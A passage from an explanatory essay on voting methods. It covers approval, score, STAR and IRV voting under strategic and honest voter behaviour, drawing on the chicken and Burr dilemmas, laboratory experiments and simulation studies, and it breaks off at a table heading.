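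Approval voting may therefore have helped voters coordinate even when many of them cast bullet votes. In every simulation, more than half the voters approved of the winner, and the other two candidates almost always had approvals from fewer than half. The main exceptions resembled the example in which C loses with 51 approvals. The simulated campaign ended in that equilibrium for some starting polls.

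Approval voting also did well when measured by total satisfaction. On a scale where each voter's favourite is worth 1 and their last choice 0, its winner fell short of the utilitarian winner by an average of 0.007 per voter, compared with 0.060 under plurality and 0.099 under anti-plurality. This scale gives every voter the same weight, however much they have at stake.

Approval voting's advantage in satisfaction came from elections with a Condorcet winner, who existed in 93.7% of the random electorates. Without one, approval campaigns settled only 19.3% of the time, and the three methods produced similar satisfaction. These cases matter less in practice because majority cycles are rarer in real elections than in random electorates.

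The restriction to three candidates is more serious. With four, a voter's best ballot may leave out a candidate they prefer to one they approve, and voters who follow the leader rule can keep changing their ballots in a cycle that never elects the Condorcet winner. The simulations therefore don't show that approval voting would do nearly as well with more than three candidates.

Durand and colleagues do not compare approval voting with IRV. They say only that IRV seems poorly suited to electing Condorcet winners, citing experiments in which voters tended to rank candidates honestly because the method was too complicated to exploit. Plurality and anti-plurality are much weaker competitors than IRV. Both force voters to support a fixed number of candidates, so approval voting's success against them shows the value of letting voters choose that number, but not whether approval ballots work better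 than ranked ones.

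## What happens when two allied groups each withhold support from the other's candidate?

In the campaigns that Durand and colleagues simulated, approval voting almost always elected the Condorcet winner, even though about two thirds of voters cast bullet votes, approving only one candidate. Bullet votes are more dangerous when a majority has two candidates of its own and its voters start to treat their second choice as a rival.

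Suppose 35 of 100 voters prefer A, then B, and 25 prefer B, then A. The other 40 support only C and have no preference between A and B. C is the last choice of 60 voters but can win if the two allied groups withhold approval from each other's candidate.

| | B's supporters also approve A | B's supporters approve only B |
|---|---|---|
| A's supporters also approve B | A 60, B 60, C 40: A and B tie | A 35, B 60, C 40: B wins |
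| A's supporters approve only A | A 60, B 25, C 40: A wins | A 35, B 25, C 40: C wins |

Game theorists call this standoff a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each group gains by holding out if the other gives way, but both get their worst result if neither does.

Electowiki's *Chicken dilemma* gives an example in which each group values its favourite at 10, the ally at 8 and C at 0. If both groups approve both candidates, the tie is worth 9 to each. If one group holds out by approving only its favourite, it gets 10 and the other gets 8. If both hold out, both get 0. In two equilibria, one group holds out and the other approves both candidates, and the payoffs don't favour either equilibrium. In a third, each group holds out at random with a probability of 1/9, so C wins one election in 81. In this third equilibrium,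 C wins more often when the groups value each other's candidate less. If the ally is worth only 5, each group holds out a third of the time and C wins one election in nine. If the ally is worth 2, C wins four in nine.

### The tipping point

In real groups, each person decides separately. Each of B's supporters who withholds takes one vote from A's possible 60, and each of A's supporters who withholds takes one from B's. C has 40 votes, so C wins only if at least 21 of A's 35 supporters (60%) and at least 21 of B's 25 (84%) withhold.

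Below that point, the candidate whose supporters withhold more support from the other wins. If ten of A's supporters and five of B's withhold support, A beats B by 55 to 50. B takes the lead if six more of B's supporters do the same, and A's supporters can then respond in the same way.

The number of withholders C needs in each group to win depends on the allies' combined lead over C, which is 60 − 40 = 20 voters here. If the allied groups had 51 voters between them and C had 49, three withholders in each group would be enough.

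Under the expected-gain formula with Electowiki's values, a supporter of A should approve B if a B–C tie is more than a quarter as likely as an A–B tie. Withholding therefore makes sense only while C looks weak. If C gains in the polls, more of the allied voters should go back to approving both candidates.

Voters may overreact to polls, however. Suppose everyone follows the leader rule after a poll in which all 100 voters named only their favourite. C leads that poll, so both allied groups approve both A and B, who tie at 60 approvals each. If the next poll puts A slightly ahead of B, both groups withhold support from the other's candidate and C wins. Kloeckner's 1,200 voters went through a similar cycle.

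The leader rule also has two stable results in this election. In one, only B's supporters approve both allies, so A gets 60 votes, C 40 and B 25. In the other, only A's supporters approve both, so B gets 60, C 40 and A 35. Either ally can therefore win, although A would beat B head-to-head by 35 to 25. Laslier's proof that a stable result elects the Condorcet winner doesn't apply, because it requires that no voter be indifferent between two candidates, and C's 40 supporters are indifferent between A and B.

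### Nagel's Burr dilemma

The political scientist Jack Nagel described the problem from the candidates' side in *The Burr dilemma in approval voting* (2007). He named it after Aaron Burr, who tied with Thomas Jefferson in the US presidential election of 1800. Smith and Smith, who support score voting, reproduce his statement of it. Two candidates who appeal to the same group each get as many votes as possible if everyone in the group supports both, so each has a reason to ask for shared support. But if everyone does this and neither candidate has other supporters, they tie. Each can then gain by asking some supporters to vote for nobody else. If the other side retaliates, the group may end up casting only bullet votes, as under plurality.

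In 1800, each presidential elector cast two votes of equal weight. The winner became president and the runner-up vice president. All 73 Democratic-Republican electors voted for both Jefferson, whom the party wanted as president, and Burr, whom it wanted as vice president. The two tied at 73 votes, ahead of President John Adams with 65, and the House of Representatives took 36 ballots to choose Jefferson.

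*"Burr's dilemma" flaw in Approval voting system*, a summary on the Center for Range Voting's website, accepts that allied voters can withhold support from each other's candidates but calls the name a mistake, since Jefferson and Burr still finished on top. This is fair about 1800, when the electors cooperated completely and the result was a tie. The election of 1796 is a better example of withholding. Some of Adams's electors withheld their second votes from his running mate, Thomas Pinckney, to keep him from overtaking Adams. Adams won, but his opponent, Jefferson, beat Pinckney by 68 votes to 59 and became vice president.

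Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2013), in *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*, reply that a tie like the one in 1800 can't be an equilibrium unless parties dictate how people vote. If everyone else in the majority approves both allies, C is no threat, and a voter should approve only the ally they think better. This rules out the tie, but candidates could still encourage withholding until C can win, as Nagel fears. Electowiki suggests that defenders of approval voting may be relying on deterrence, because a group can hardly organize a defection without provoking the other to retaliate. Ossipoff (2012), in *Approval/Score Voting Details*, treats a defecting faction as the worst case for both approval and score voting.

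### Scores, stars and rankings

If voters score candidates from 0 to 5 and both allied groups honestly give their second choice a 4, A has 275 points, B 265 and C 200. Three of B's supporters can elect B by cutting A's score to 0, which leaves A with 263. Three of A's supporters can undo this by cutting B's score to 0. If everyone in both groups gives the other group's candidate a 0, C wins with 200 points to A's 175 and B's 125.

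Middle scores let voters withhold some support from the allied group's candidate without electing C. C wins only if B's supporters give A less than 1 point on average and A's supporters give B less than about 2.1 points. But strategic voters in a large electorate have no reason to use middle scores, so they face the same conflict as under approval voting.

The Sightline Institute (2017), a think tank in Seattle, argues that voters are less likely to cast bullet votes under STAR voting, because even a low score for a second choice can help that candidate in the runoff. If both groups give their ally no stars, A and C reach the runoff and C wins by 40 to 35. If B's supporters each give A one star instead, A wins by 60 to 40.

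STAR doesn't remove the conflict entirely, though. If A's supporters give B 2 stars and B's supporters give A none, C gets 200 points, B 195 and A 175. B reaches the runoff instead of A and beats C 60 to 40. The Sightline Institute acknowledges that a score for a less-liked candidate can push a voter's favourite out of the runoff.

IRV elects A. B is eliminated with 25 first-place votes, those ballots go to A, and A beats C by 60 to 40. B's supporters can't hurt B by ranking A second. If they ranked nobody after B, C would beat A by 40 to 35, a result they like less.

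Suppose two allied groups support A and B, B's group is the smaller, and both oppose C. Electowiki describes a "chicken dilemma criterion", which requires that the smaller group can't elect B by withholding support from A. Instant-runoff voting (IRV) passes in this case, but only because it elects C if B's supporters withhold support from A. Approval voting fails because B wins if B's supporters don't approve A while A's supporters still approve B.

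In the article's abstract, Nagel suggests IRV or the Coombs rule as alternatives. The Coombs rule eliminates the candidate whom the most voters rank last, who is C in this election. IRV does well here because it first eliminates the weaker ally, whereas in the first section's electorate it first eliminated the Condorcet winner.

### Divided majorities in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (1996), Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues tested plurality, approval voting and the Borda count on a divided majority. They put students at the University of Iowa into groups of 14. Four voters ranked Orange first and Green second, four ranked Green first and Orange second, and six preferred Blue. Each Orange or Green voter earned $1.60 if their favourite won, $1.20 if their allies' candidate won and $0.30 if Blue won. Everyone knew how many voters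 of each kind there were and what each kind would earn. Each group held eight elections, for a total of 288, and half the groups took a non-binding poll before each election.

Under approval voting, if Blue's supporters approve only Blue, at least three of the four voters in each allied group must withhold approval from the other group's candidate for Blue to win outright. In the experiment, allied voters approved both Orange and Green on 46% of ballots without polls and 37% with polls. Blue often came close, but never won by more than one vote. Plurality elections usually became two-candidate races in which the third candidate got about 10% of the vote.

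Polls helped under plurality because the allied voters could use them to choose which candidate to support together. Orange and Green were apart in 44 of 48 polls, and the one ahead then won or tied for first place 41 times. Orange and Green were tied in the other four polls, and Blue then won three of those elections and tied for first in the fourth.

Under approval voting, voters tended to respond to polls in ways that made the predictions wrong. Of 43 polls with a single leader, only 23 correctly predicted an outright winner. Blue led five polls, but lost four of those elections and tied for first in the other. Voters in the allied groups were more likely to approve both groups' candidates when Blue was ahead.

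Some voters tried to use the polls to influence how others voted. About 23% of the allied voters' poll responses were ballots that could never be their best choice in a single election, such as one supporting Blue or one supporting nobody. Forsythe and colleagues suggest that these voters hoped to frighten the other allied group into approving both allied candidates. Blue's supporters had an incentive to make Blue look weak instead, and about half of their poll responses were something other than a ballot supporting only Blue.

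Granic (2016), in *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, added a compromise candidate, D, who was every voter's second choice and the Condorcet winner. The experiment had 336 participants in groups of seven. In each group, two voters liked A best and two liked C best, and all four ranked B last. The other three liked B best. Some groups knew all the voters' preferences, while in others each voter knew only their own preferences and the results of past elections.

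The table shows how often the minority's candidate won in the two experiments, counting ties as fractions of a victory.

| Experiment | Plurality | Approval | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsythe and colleagues, without polls | 26% | 19% | 10% |
| Forsythe and colleagues, with polls | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| Granic, preferences known | 35% | 17% | 7% |
| Granic, preferences unknown | 47% | 24% | 9% |

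In Forsythe and colleagues' study, the minority's candidate won less often under approval voting than under plurality in every comparison. This evidence is weak because each combination of voting rule and poll condition had only one set of 28 participants, and the overall difference among the three rules was only marginally significant. In Granic's experiment, plurality voters learned to defeat B, and by the last elections plurality and approval voting did not differ significantly in how often B lost.

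Approval voting had a clearer advantage over plurality in electing the compromise candidate, D. When voters didn't know one another's preferences, D won 62% of elections under approval voting, 72% under the Borda count and only 9% under plurality. D was nobody's favourite, so sincere plurality ballots didn't show D's support. Even in the last elections of the experiment, D won only 38% of plurality elections. When voters knew everyone's preferences, D won 75% of elections under approval voting, 73% under the Borda count and 54% under plurality.

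The Borda count may have done best against the minority's candidate because it discourages withholding. In the three-candidate experiment, voters had to give 2 points to one candidate and 1 to another, so an allied voter who gave their favourite 2 points could deny the ally a point only by giving it to Blue. Allied voters did this on only 14% to 19% of their ballots. Neither experiment tested IRV, so they don't show whether ranked ballots would have protected the majority better than approval ballots.

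### When the majority is unsure which ally is better

Voters in these experiments knew which candidate they preferred. In *One Person, Many Votes*, Bouton and Castanheira (2012) considered a majority whose voters all want the better of A and B but have different information about which is better. These voters have to pool their information as well as defeat C.

Under plurality, voters who want to defeat C and also elect the better of A and B may have to choose between these goals. If they all vote for A, they defeat C but learn nothing about whether B is better. If they each vote according to their own information, they may split the vote and elect C.

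Approval voting lets majority voters unite against their shared opponent, C, while still showing which of the two allied candidates they think is better. When many of them cast bullet votes, approving only one ally, C is a threat, so a voter should approve both. A voter does more good by approving only the ally their information favours if nearly all the others approve both, because C is then no threat. Bouton and Castanheira prove that in a large electorate these incentives lead to a single equilibrium, in which the expected winner is the candidate the majority would choose if it had all the information.

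An earlier version of the paper, *One Person Many Votes* (2008), shows that the result still holds if some voters, but not too many, have truly opposed preferences. This gives little reassurance about the 35/25/40 election, where the two groups would disagree about A and B no matter how much they learned.

Bouton and colleagues tested the theory with 432 participants in groups of 12. At the start of each election, a computer chose a red or a blue jar at random and showed each voter one ball from it. In the main version, the ball's colour matched the jar two thirds of the time. The voters then chose among Red, Blue and Gray, and the computer added seven or nine votes for Gray. Each voter earned 200 cents if the winner matched the jar, 110 if the other colour won and 20 if Gray won. Each group held 100 elections.

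If everyone votes for the colour of their own ball under plurality, Gray should win 23% of the time with seven extra votes and 71% with nine. In the approval equilibrium, Gray should win less than 1% of the time with seven extra votes and 1.5% with nine.

With seven votes for Gray, about 91% of plurality ballots matched the colour of the voter's own ball. With nine votes for Gray, every group settled on one colour and ignored the balls, but only after 21 to 83 elections. Gray still won 10% of the elections in the second half of those sessions.

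Voters earned more under approval voting than under plurality, whether Gray had seven votes or nine. In the second half, they averaged 184 cents under approval and 139 under plurality when Gray had seven votes, and 169 and 148 when Gray had nine. Gray won less often under approval voting in every comparison. The 184-cent average means Gray won at most about 9% of those elections, since each Gray victory cost every voter 180 cents compared with the best result.

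Under approval voting, many participants always approved both colours, while many others always approved only the colour of their ball. This differed somewhat from the theory, which assumed that voters with the same information would all choose at random between one and two approvals, with the same probabilities.

Bouton and colleagues show that this split between voters can also be an equilibrium. With seven votes for Gray, three voters always approve both colours and the other nine approve only their own. One colour must get at least five of those nine votes, which gives it at least eight in total, so Gray can't win. In this equilibrium, 25% of ballots approve both colours, close to the 24% observed in the second half.

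A similar division of labour could keep C from winning the 35/25/40 election. If just six of B's supporters always approved A, A would have at least 41 votes. But if A's supporters all withheld approval from B, those six would help elect their second choice instead of their favourite. The voters in the jar experiment didn't face this conflict, because they all earned the same amount whichever candidate won.

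## Who gains when some voters are strategic and others are honest?

When a majority is divided into allied groups, each group can exploit the others' support. A group can gain in much the same way from opponents who vote honestly.

Suppose 100 voters score three candidates from 0 to 10. A has 60 supporters, who give A 10 and B 5. B has 40, who give B 10 and A 4. Everyone gives C 0. If everyone votes honestly, A wins by 760 points to 700.

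C has no chance of winning, so by the expected-gain formula, A's supporters should give B no points and B's supporters should give A none. If only B's supporters do this, B wins 700 to 600. If both camps do, A wins 600 to 400.

B's victory is hard to defend because a majority prefers A to each rival. If the points measure satisfaction, A is also the utilitarian winner. When B wins instead of A, B's 40 supporters gain 6 points each, or 240 in total, while A's 60 supporters lose 5 each, or 300.

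### How uneven the exaggeration must be

Each of B's supporters who exaggerates takes 4 points from A, and each of A's supporters who exaggerates takes 5 from B. If a share g of B's camp and a share f of A's camp exaggerate, A's lead is

(760 − 160g) − (700 − 300f) = 60 + 300f − 160g

A therefore wins when 60 + 300f is greater than 160g.

| Voters who exaggerate | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
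| Nobody | 760 | 700 | A |
| 16 of B's 40 | 696 | 700 | B |
| All of B's 40 | 600 | 700 | B |
| All of B's 40 and 21 of A's 60 | 600 | 595 | A |
| Everyone | 600 | 400 | A |

B can win only if its supporters exaggerate much more often than A's. If a fifth of A's supporters exaggerate, more than three quarters of B's must do so. If more than a third of A's supporters exaggerate, B can't win even if all of B's do. If A's honest lead were smaller, B could win with a smaller difference between the camps.

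If the same share f of each camp exaggerates, A's lead is 60 + 140f, so A always wins. This depends on A having both the most points on honest ballots and the larger camp. In the second section's 55/45 election, A had more supporters but B had far more points on honest ballots. A overtakes B in that election once 80% of each camp exaggerates, so strategy can change a result even when it is equally common in both camps.

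Bad information can do as much damage as one-sided strategy. Suppose some of A's supporters wrongly believe that the real race is between B and C. Their best strategy would then be to raise B's score from 5 to 10. If 13 of them do this and everyone else is honest, B wins by 765 to 760. B's supporters therefore have a reason to overstate C's chances, as well as to exaggerate the scores on their own ballots.

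B's supporters would have no such opportunity under plurality or IRV, where A wins at once with 60 first choices, or under STAR, where A wins the runoff 60 to 40. The Center for Range Voting responds to such comparisons in *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters (Executive Summary)*, reporting that score voting still beat IRV in simulations designed to make one-sided strategy a severe problem.

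### Lehtinen's mixed electorates

Approval voting has no middle scores to exaggerate, but honest and strategic voters can still differ in how often they approve a second choice. *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (Lehtinen, 2008) compared entirely honest electorates with entirely strategic ones. Approval voting elected the utilitarian winner fairly often in both. Under plurality, strategic voting raised the frequency of electing the utilitarian winner from about 35% to as much as 95%, according to a review in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka, 2022).

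In the 2010 study, Lehtinen simulated elections with both honest and strategic voters. Each election had 2,000 voters and three candidates, and there were 1,000 elections for each combination of assumptions. Honest voters followed the midpoint rule from the second section. Strategic voters applied the expected-gain formula to noisy but quite accurate polls, with typical errors between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points. Because the polls showed how people would vote if everyone were honest, strategic voters did not account for one another's strategic voting.

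Lehtinen also varied how much voters liked their second choices. In the most informative simulations, candidates A, B and C were each the favourite of about a third of the voters. Voters who ranked A second liked A a lot, while voters who ranked C second cared little for C. When these differences were large, A was nearly always the utilitarian winner.

When Lehtinen picked half the voters at random to be strategic, both methods still did reasonably well, and approval voting did better than plurality. The results were milder versions of those from all-honest and all-strategic electorates.

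The results changed when voters' rankings of the candidates affected whether they voted strategically. Approval voting was much more sensitive to this than plurality, because strategic voters gave far fewer second approvals than honest ones. A candidate's total therefore depended heavily on which voters were strategic. Lehtinen had expected approval voting to cope well, because honest approval ballots already contain some information about the strength of preferences.

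In a simplified example, candidates A, B and C each have 200 supporters, who split evenly between the other two for second place. Among honest voters, 70% of those who rank A second also approve A; the figure is 50% for B and 30% for C. The midpoint rule produces these percentages at one intermediate setting of Lehtinen's model. To keep the arithmetic simple, strategic voters here approve only their favourite, although Lehtinen's sometimes approved two candidates.

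| Strategic voters | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 340 | 300 | 260 | A |
| A's supporters | 340 | 250 | 230 | A |
| B's supporters | 270 | 300 | 230 | B |
| C's supporters | 270 | 250 | 260 | A |
| Everyone except A's supporters | 200 | 250 | 230 | B |
| Everyone except B's supporters | 270 | 200 | 230 | A |
| Everyone except C's supporters | 270 | 250 | 200 | A |

If only B's supporters are strategic, they withhold 70 approvals from A, while B still gets all 100 second approvals from the other camps. In Lehtinen's simulations, B won almost every such election when A's advantage in satisfaction was large. B's supporters got their favourite, but the electorate as a whole was worse off.

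A's supporters do even worse if they are the only honest voters. They give 80 approvals to A's rivals, but the rivals' supporters give none to A, so A finishes last. Lehtinen found that the utilitarian winner was very rarely elected in this case too.

### Why plurality reacted differently

Under plurality, a strategic voter gives up their favourite and votes for their second choice. Under approval voting, most of the strategic voters in Lehtinen's model instead withdrew support from their second choice. The same strategic voters could therefore help the utilitarian winner under one method and hurt that candidate under the other.

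Plurality did better when only B's supporters were strategic than when strategic voters were spread at random, because many of B's supporters switched to A. It did worse than with honest voters when only A's supporters were strategic, because some of them switched away from A. A's strategic supporters mostly harmed themselves, and would have returned to honest voting if they had known that nobody else was being strategic. Under approval voting, B's supporters had no such reason to stop, because their strategy was working.

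Lehtinen then chose two of the six possible rankings at random and made only the voters with those rankings strategic. On average, plurality elected the utilitarian winner somewhat more often than approval voting did. Plurality improved considerably when the polls also showed how satisfied voters would be with each candidate, and when voters would not abandon their favourite for someone they liked only slightly more than their last choice. Approval voting gained little from these changes.

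These results are a serious warning for approval voting, but the simulations' assumptions made a problem more likely to appear. The three candidates had similar numbers of first choices, so second approvals decided most elections. All voters with the same ranking also behaved the same way, which Lehtinen acknowledged was unrealistic. In real elections, most such groups probably contain both honest and strategic voters. Lehtinen saw no particular reason why being strategic should depend on a voter's ranking, and if it doesn't, the findings are much less damaging to approval voting.

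### When the other voters are expressive

An expressive voter uses the ballot to show a preference and ignores the candidates' chances of winning. Durand and colleagues added such voters to their simulated campaigns. When everyone was strategic, approval voting had elected the Condorcet winner 99.96% of the time. It isn't obvious what an expressive voter would do with an approval ballot, so they tried two definitions.

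Under the stricter definition, expressive voters approve only their favourite, as they would if nobody else were voting. Approval voting still elected the Condorcet winner clearly more often than plurality did when half the electorate voted this way. It also came closer to electing the utilitarian winner, especially if expressive voters were at most two thirds of the electorate.

The advantage must disappear if everyone is expressive in this sense, because all the approval ballots are then plurality ballots and both methods elect whoever has the most first choices. If the shares of the six possible rankings are random, that candidate is the Condorcet winner in 119/135 (about 88%) of the cases where one exists. Replacing all the strategic voters with expressive ones would therefore lower approval voting's success rate from almost 100% to about 88%. It would raise plurality's from 66% to the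 same level, because expressive voters ignore the random first poll.

Under the looser definition, expressive voters may cast any sincere ballot, and they choose the one that gives them the best expected result. With three candidates, a strategic approval ballot is always sincere, so the limit to sincere ballots changes nothing under approval voting. Under plurality, the only sincere vote is for the favourite, so these voters can't respond to the polls. Approval voting did better than plurality whatever the share of expressive voters.

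This second comparison doesn't measure how approval voting treats people who don't respond to the polls, because under this definition everyone does. The stricter definition is more relevant to a mixed electorate.

Durand and colleagues think even the stricter comparison may understate approval voting's advantage, because they assumed the same share of expressive voters under each method. Some people who would refuse to abandon their favourite under plurality might approve a second candidate as well. More voters could then be strategic under approval voting, which would help it in these simulations. In Lehtinen's simulations, the effect of having more strategic voters depended on which voters were strategic.

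### Why the two studies disagree

In Lehtinen's model, half of the honest voters approved two candidates when their preferences were evenly distributed. In Durand and colleagues' model, strictly expressive voters never approved two, but about 32% of ballots did when everyone was strategic. Making an honest voter strategic therefore tended to remove second approvals in Lehtinen's model and add them in Durand and colleagues'.

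A second approval often helps a compromise candidate. In Lehtinen's work, strategic voters could defeat such a candidate by withholding approvals that honest voters would have given. In Durand and colleagues' simulations, strategic voters could instead elect a compromise candidate whom bullet votes would have defeated.

Durand and colleagues also didn't make expressive voting depend on which candidate a person supported, so their simulations are closer to Lehtinen's random mixture, in which approval voting did well too. The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Lehtinen's worst results came from a situation that Durand and colleagues did not test.

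One-sided strategy can still hurt voters who cast only bullet votes. In the first section's example, 40 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, A, C. B wins if everyone follows the leader rule. But if C's supporters always approve only C while everyone else is strategic, A wins with 65 approvals to C's 35 and B's 25, and C's supporters get their last choice.

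If instead only C's supporters are strategic and everyone else approves one candidate, B wins with 60 approvals to A's 40 and C's 35. By being strategic, C's supporters get a better result for themselves and also elect the Condorcet winner. One-sided strategy therefore has no fixed effect on the quality of the result, though C's supporters do better by being strategic in both versions of this election.

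A real electorate may well contain both kinds of honest voter, those who approve everyone they like and those who approve only their favourite. Neither study mixed the two. If the first kind were concentrated in one camp, that camp could lose to a rival whose honest supporters cast bullet votes, even if nobody voted strategically.

### Judges, parties and depth of reasoning

A strategic voter can matter more in a small group. Ianovski and colleagues simulated groups in which one voter knew everyone else's ballot and cast the best possible ballot in response. In most of the simulations, ten voters chose among 3 to 100 candidates. The study covered 15 methods that award points by rank, including several in which everyone must approve the same fixed number of candidates, but not ordinary approval voting.

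The strategic voter usually made the result worse for the group. Plurality was one of the few methods that improved, but it still ranked last. Approving exactly half the candidates worked very well when voters preferred candidates close to their own position. Centrist candidates were in the top half of most ballots, so the strategic voter could do little more than choose which centrist won. The quality of results was measured from voters' rankings alone, so these findings don't conflict with Lehtinen's argument that strategy can help by revealing the strength of preferences.

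Their review of earlier work includes a study by Chen and Yang of open primaries, in which supporters of one party may help choose the other party's candidate. When these visiting voters are strategic, they choose an extremist who will be easy to beat in the general election. Total satisfaction was lowest when only the visitors were strategic. It was highest when everyone was strategic, because the party's own voters responded by choosing a more moderate candidate. The 60/40 score election is similar in that A loses only when one side is much more strategic than the other.

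*Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (2012) measures how much a strategic group harms honest voters. According to Ianovski and colleagues, it simulated Borda count elections using a model based on votes from Dublin West. The strategic group often had a very good chance of changing the winner, but honest voters never lost more than 5% of their satisfaction. The group was most likely to succeed with a candidate whom many honest voters already liked.

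In the 60/40 election, by contrast, one-sided strategy halves the satisfaction of A's supporters. They all prefer A and have the same moderate opinion of B, so none of them gains when B wins. The average loss among honest voters can therefore be small even when one camp loses a lot.

These models mostly divide voters into those who are strategic and those who aren't. *Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation* (2017) instead allows for different depths of reasoning. Level-0 voters are honest, level-1 voters choose the best reply to honest voters, and level-2 voters choose the best reply to a mixture of levels 0 and 1. The paper focuses on elections in which everyone must approve the same number of candidates, but its levels are also useful for thinking about approval and score voting.

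In the 60/40 election, level-1 and level-2 supporters of B both give A a 0. With only two candidates in contention, a voter's best ballot is the same whatever the other voters do, so reasoning beyond level 1 gains the voter nothing.

Deeper reasoning does matter in the previous section's divided majority, where 35 voters prefer A, 25 prefer the allied candidate B, and 40 support only C. If honest voters in both allied groups approve A and B, level-1 voters see that C is no threat and approve only their favourite. If everyone in both groups does this, C wins. Level-2 voters who expect many others to withhold approval approve both allies. The majority is safer with a mixture of levels than with level-1 voters alone, although those who approve both candidates may help elect their second choice.

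None of this shows what happens when some voters have better polls than others. Lehtinen suggested studying this by giving some voters more accurate information, but left it for later work.

### Is unequal strategy unfair?

The usual objection to strategic voting is that everyone has one vote, but people who understand strategy get more out of theirs. Dowding and van Hees (2006), in *In Praise of Manipulation*, trace this argument to the economist Mark Satterthwaite's 1973 doctoral thesis. They accept that knowledgeable voters have an advantage, but blame unequal information rather than strategy itself. In their view, a good democracy needs citizens who understand the voting method, know their own preferences and have some idea of what others want, and the chance to vote strategically gives people a reason to learn these things.

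Dowding and van Hees's reply is more convincing as a case for better polls and public education than as a defence of one-sided strategy, because the people with the most to gain from learning may not be the ones who do it. They concede that the resulting inequality could be very harmful in some elections.

Some evidence on who votes strategically comes from British plurality elections. Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, used surveys from the 2005, 2010 and 2015 general elections to estimate whether each voter would get a better expected result by deserting their favourite. They then compared how often people deserted when it would help and when it wouldn't, so that a group would not rate as more strategic merely because it deserted often.

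Older voters were more strategic than younger ones, and richer voters were generally more strategic than poorer ones, although the income gap varied between elections. Education made little difference. Voters on the left may have been slightly more strategic than those on the right, but this result depended on the details of the analysis.

These findings suggest that strategic voting varies somewhat with voters' characteristics but is not concentrated in one political camp. The gaps by age and income were smaller than those in turnout but favoured the same groups. Such gaps could affect an approval or score election if age or income strongly predicted support for a candidate. But plurality requires strategic voters to abandon their favourite, so the gaps may be different under methods that don't. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023) notes that there is almost no research outside the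 laboratory on how common strategic voting is under approval voting, STAR or IRV.

The British results also complicate Dowding and van Hees's explanation, because differences in how accurately people judged the candidates' chances did not easily account for the gaps by age and income. Eggers and Vivyan found some evidence that older people approached voting more pragmatically. Better information alone might therefore leave much of the inequality.

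Differences in attitude may be especially important under score voting because exaggeration is so easy. In *range voting harmful*, Eppstein writes that people might still score candidates truthfully because they want the result to reflect the whole group's wishes, think honesty is the proper way to behave, don't realize they have a choice, or want to avoid the effort of strategy. Most of these people could work out how to exaggerate, so their disadvantage comes more from their principles or habits than from a lack of skill. Eppstein remarks that score voting would suit someone who expects their own faction to be strategic and their opponents to be honest.

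### Fairness and total satisfaction

*A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (Lehtinen, 2015) argues that the best candidate is the one who gives voters the most total satisfaction, and that strategic voting is typically beneficial by this standard. Strategic votes tend to go to widely liked candidates and away from those whom many voters dislike. On this view, an advantage for strategic voters is objectionable only if it leads to a worse winner.

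Although nobody can reliably compare different people's satisfaction, Lehtinen argues that theorists can still compare voting methods by applying them all to the same assumed utilities. This is reasonable for simulations, but it can't show whether strategy improved the result of a particular election.

Fairness and total satisfaction can conflict. Suppose that in the 60/40 example B's supporters have twice as much at stake as A's, so that B is worth 20 to each of them and A is worth 8. They must still score the candidates from 0 to 10, so honest ballots elect A by 760 to 700, even though B would give the electorate 1,100 units of satisfaction and A would give 920. If only B's supporters exaggerate, B wins and total satisfaction is higher, but A's supporters lose because they were honest.

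One-sided strategy improves welfare in this election only because B's supporters, the more strategic camp, happen to have more at stake. Their strategy did not reveal this, because with only two candidates able to win, they would have had the same reason to exaggerate if they had cared half as much. They would have cast the same ballots, and the result would have been worse for the electorate.

The argument that strategic voting raises total satisfaction is stronger for plurality than for score or approval voting. Honest plurality ballots contain nothing about second choices, so strategic voters can add useful information by moving to a compromise candidate. Honest score ballots, and approval ballots from voters who use the midpoint rule, already contain some of that information, and strategic voters may remove it. In Lehtinen's own simulations, one-sided strategy under approval voting often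 helped the strategic voters but lowered total satisfaction.

Eppstein suggests that if strategic voters will use only the ends of the scale, approval voting puts other voters on a more equal footing by making everyone do the same. This stops people from weakening their ballots with middle scores, but they must still decide whom to approve. In the original 60/40 election, A's supporters place B exactly at the midpoint, while B's supporters place A below it. If half of A's supporters approve B and none of B's supporters approve A, B wins 70 to 60, with every ballot honest. A wins only if fewer than 20 of A's 60 supporters approve B.

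## Which method elects better candidates in simulations of honest, strategic and mixed electorates?

As the 60/40 score election showed, one-sided strategy can raise or lower total satisfaction, depending on how much each voter has at stake. Anyone can construct such an example to favour any method, so researchers simulate thousands of elections and average the results, although they must still decide what a typical election looks like.

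### How a simulated election works

Wolk and colleagues describe the usual steps in a simulation. The researcher creates voters and candidates, assigns each voter a utility for every candidate, and runs a mock poll. The voters then fill in their ballots, based either on their preferences alone or also on the poll, and the program finds each method's winner. Because the utilities are known, the program can also identify the utilitarian winner.

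The satisfaction lost by electing someone else is called regret, and a method's Bayesian regret is its average regret over many elections. Lower is better, but the size of the number depends on the units of utility. Voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) avoids this by comparing the method with a random choice of winner. The statistician Jameson Quinn, in a 2017 study for the Center for Election Science, links the two measures with this formula:

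VSE = 1 − (Bayesian regret of the method / Bayesian regret of a random winner)

A method that always elects the utilitarian winner scores 100%, and one that does no better than a random pick scores 0%.

If each of the first section's 100 voters values a favourite at 5, a second choice at 2 and a last choice at 0, total satisfaction is 275 with B as winner, 250 with A and 175 with C. IRV elects A, for a regret of 25. A random winner gives an average of 233.3, for a regret of 41.7, so IRV scores 1 − 25/41.7 = 40%. If second choices are worth only 1, A becomes the utilitarian winner, so IRV scores 100% and a method that elects B scores 0%. The methods' scores therefore depend on utilities that the researcher has to make up.

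### Smith's regret study

Smith (2000) ran the first large study of this kind in *Range voting*, comparing about 30 methods in 144 settings. The settings had 5 to 200 voters, two to five candidates and six ways of assigning utilities. The simplest way makes every utility an independent random number. The table converts Smith's regrets for 20 honest voters with these random utilities into VSE. Honest approval voters approve every candidate whose utility to them is above their average across the candidates.

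| Method | 2 candidates | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
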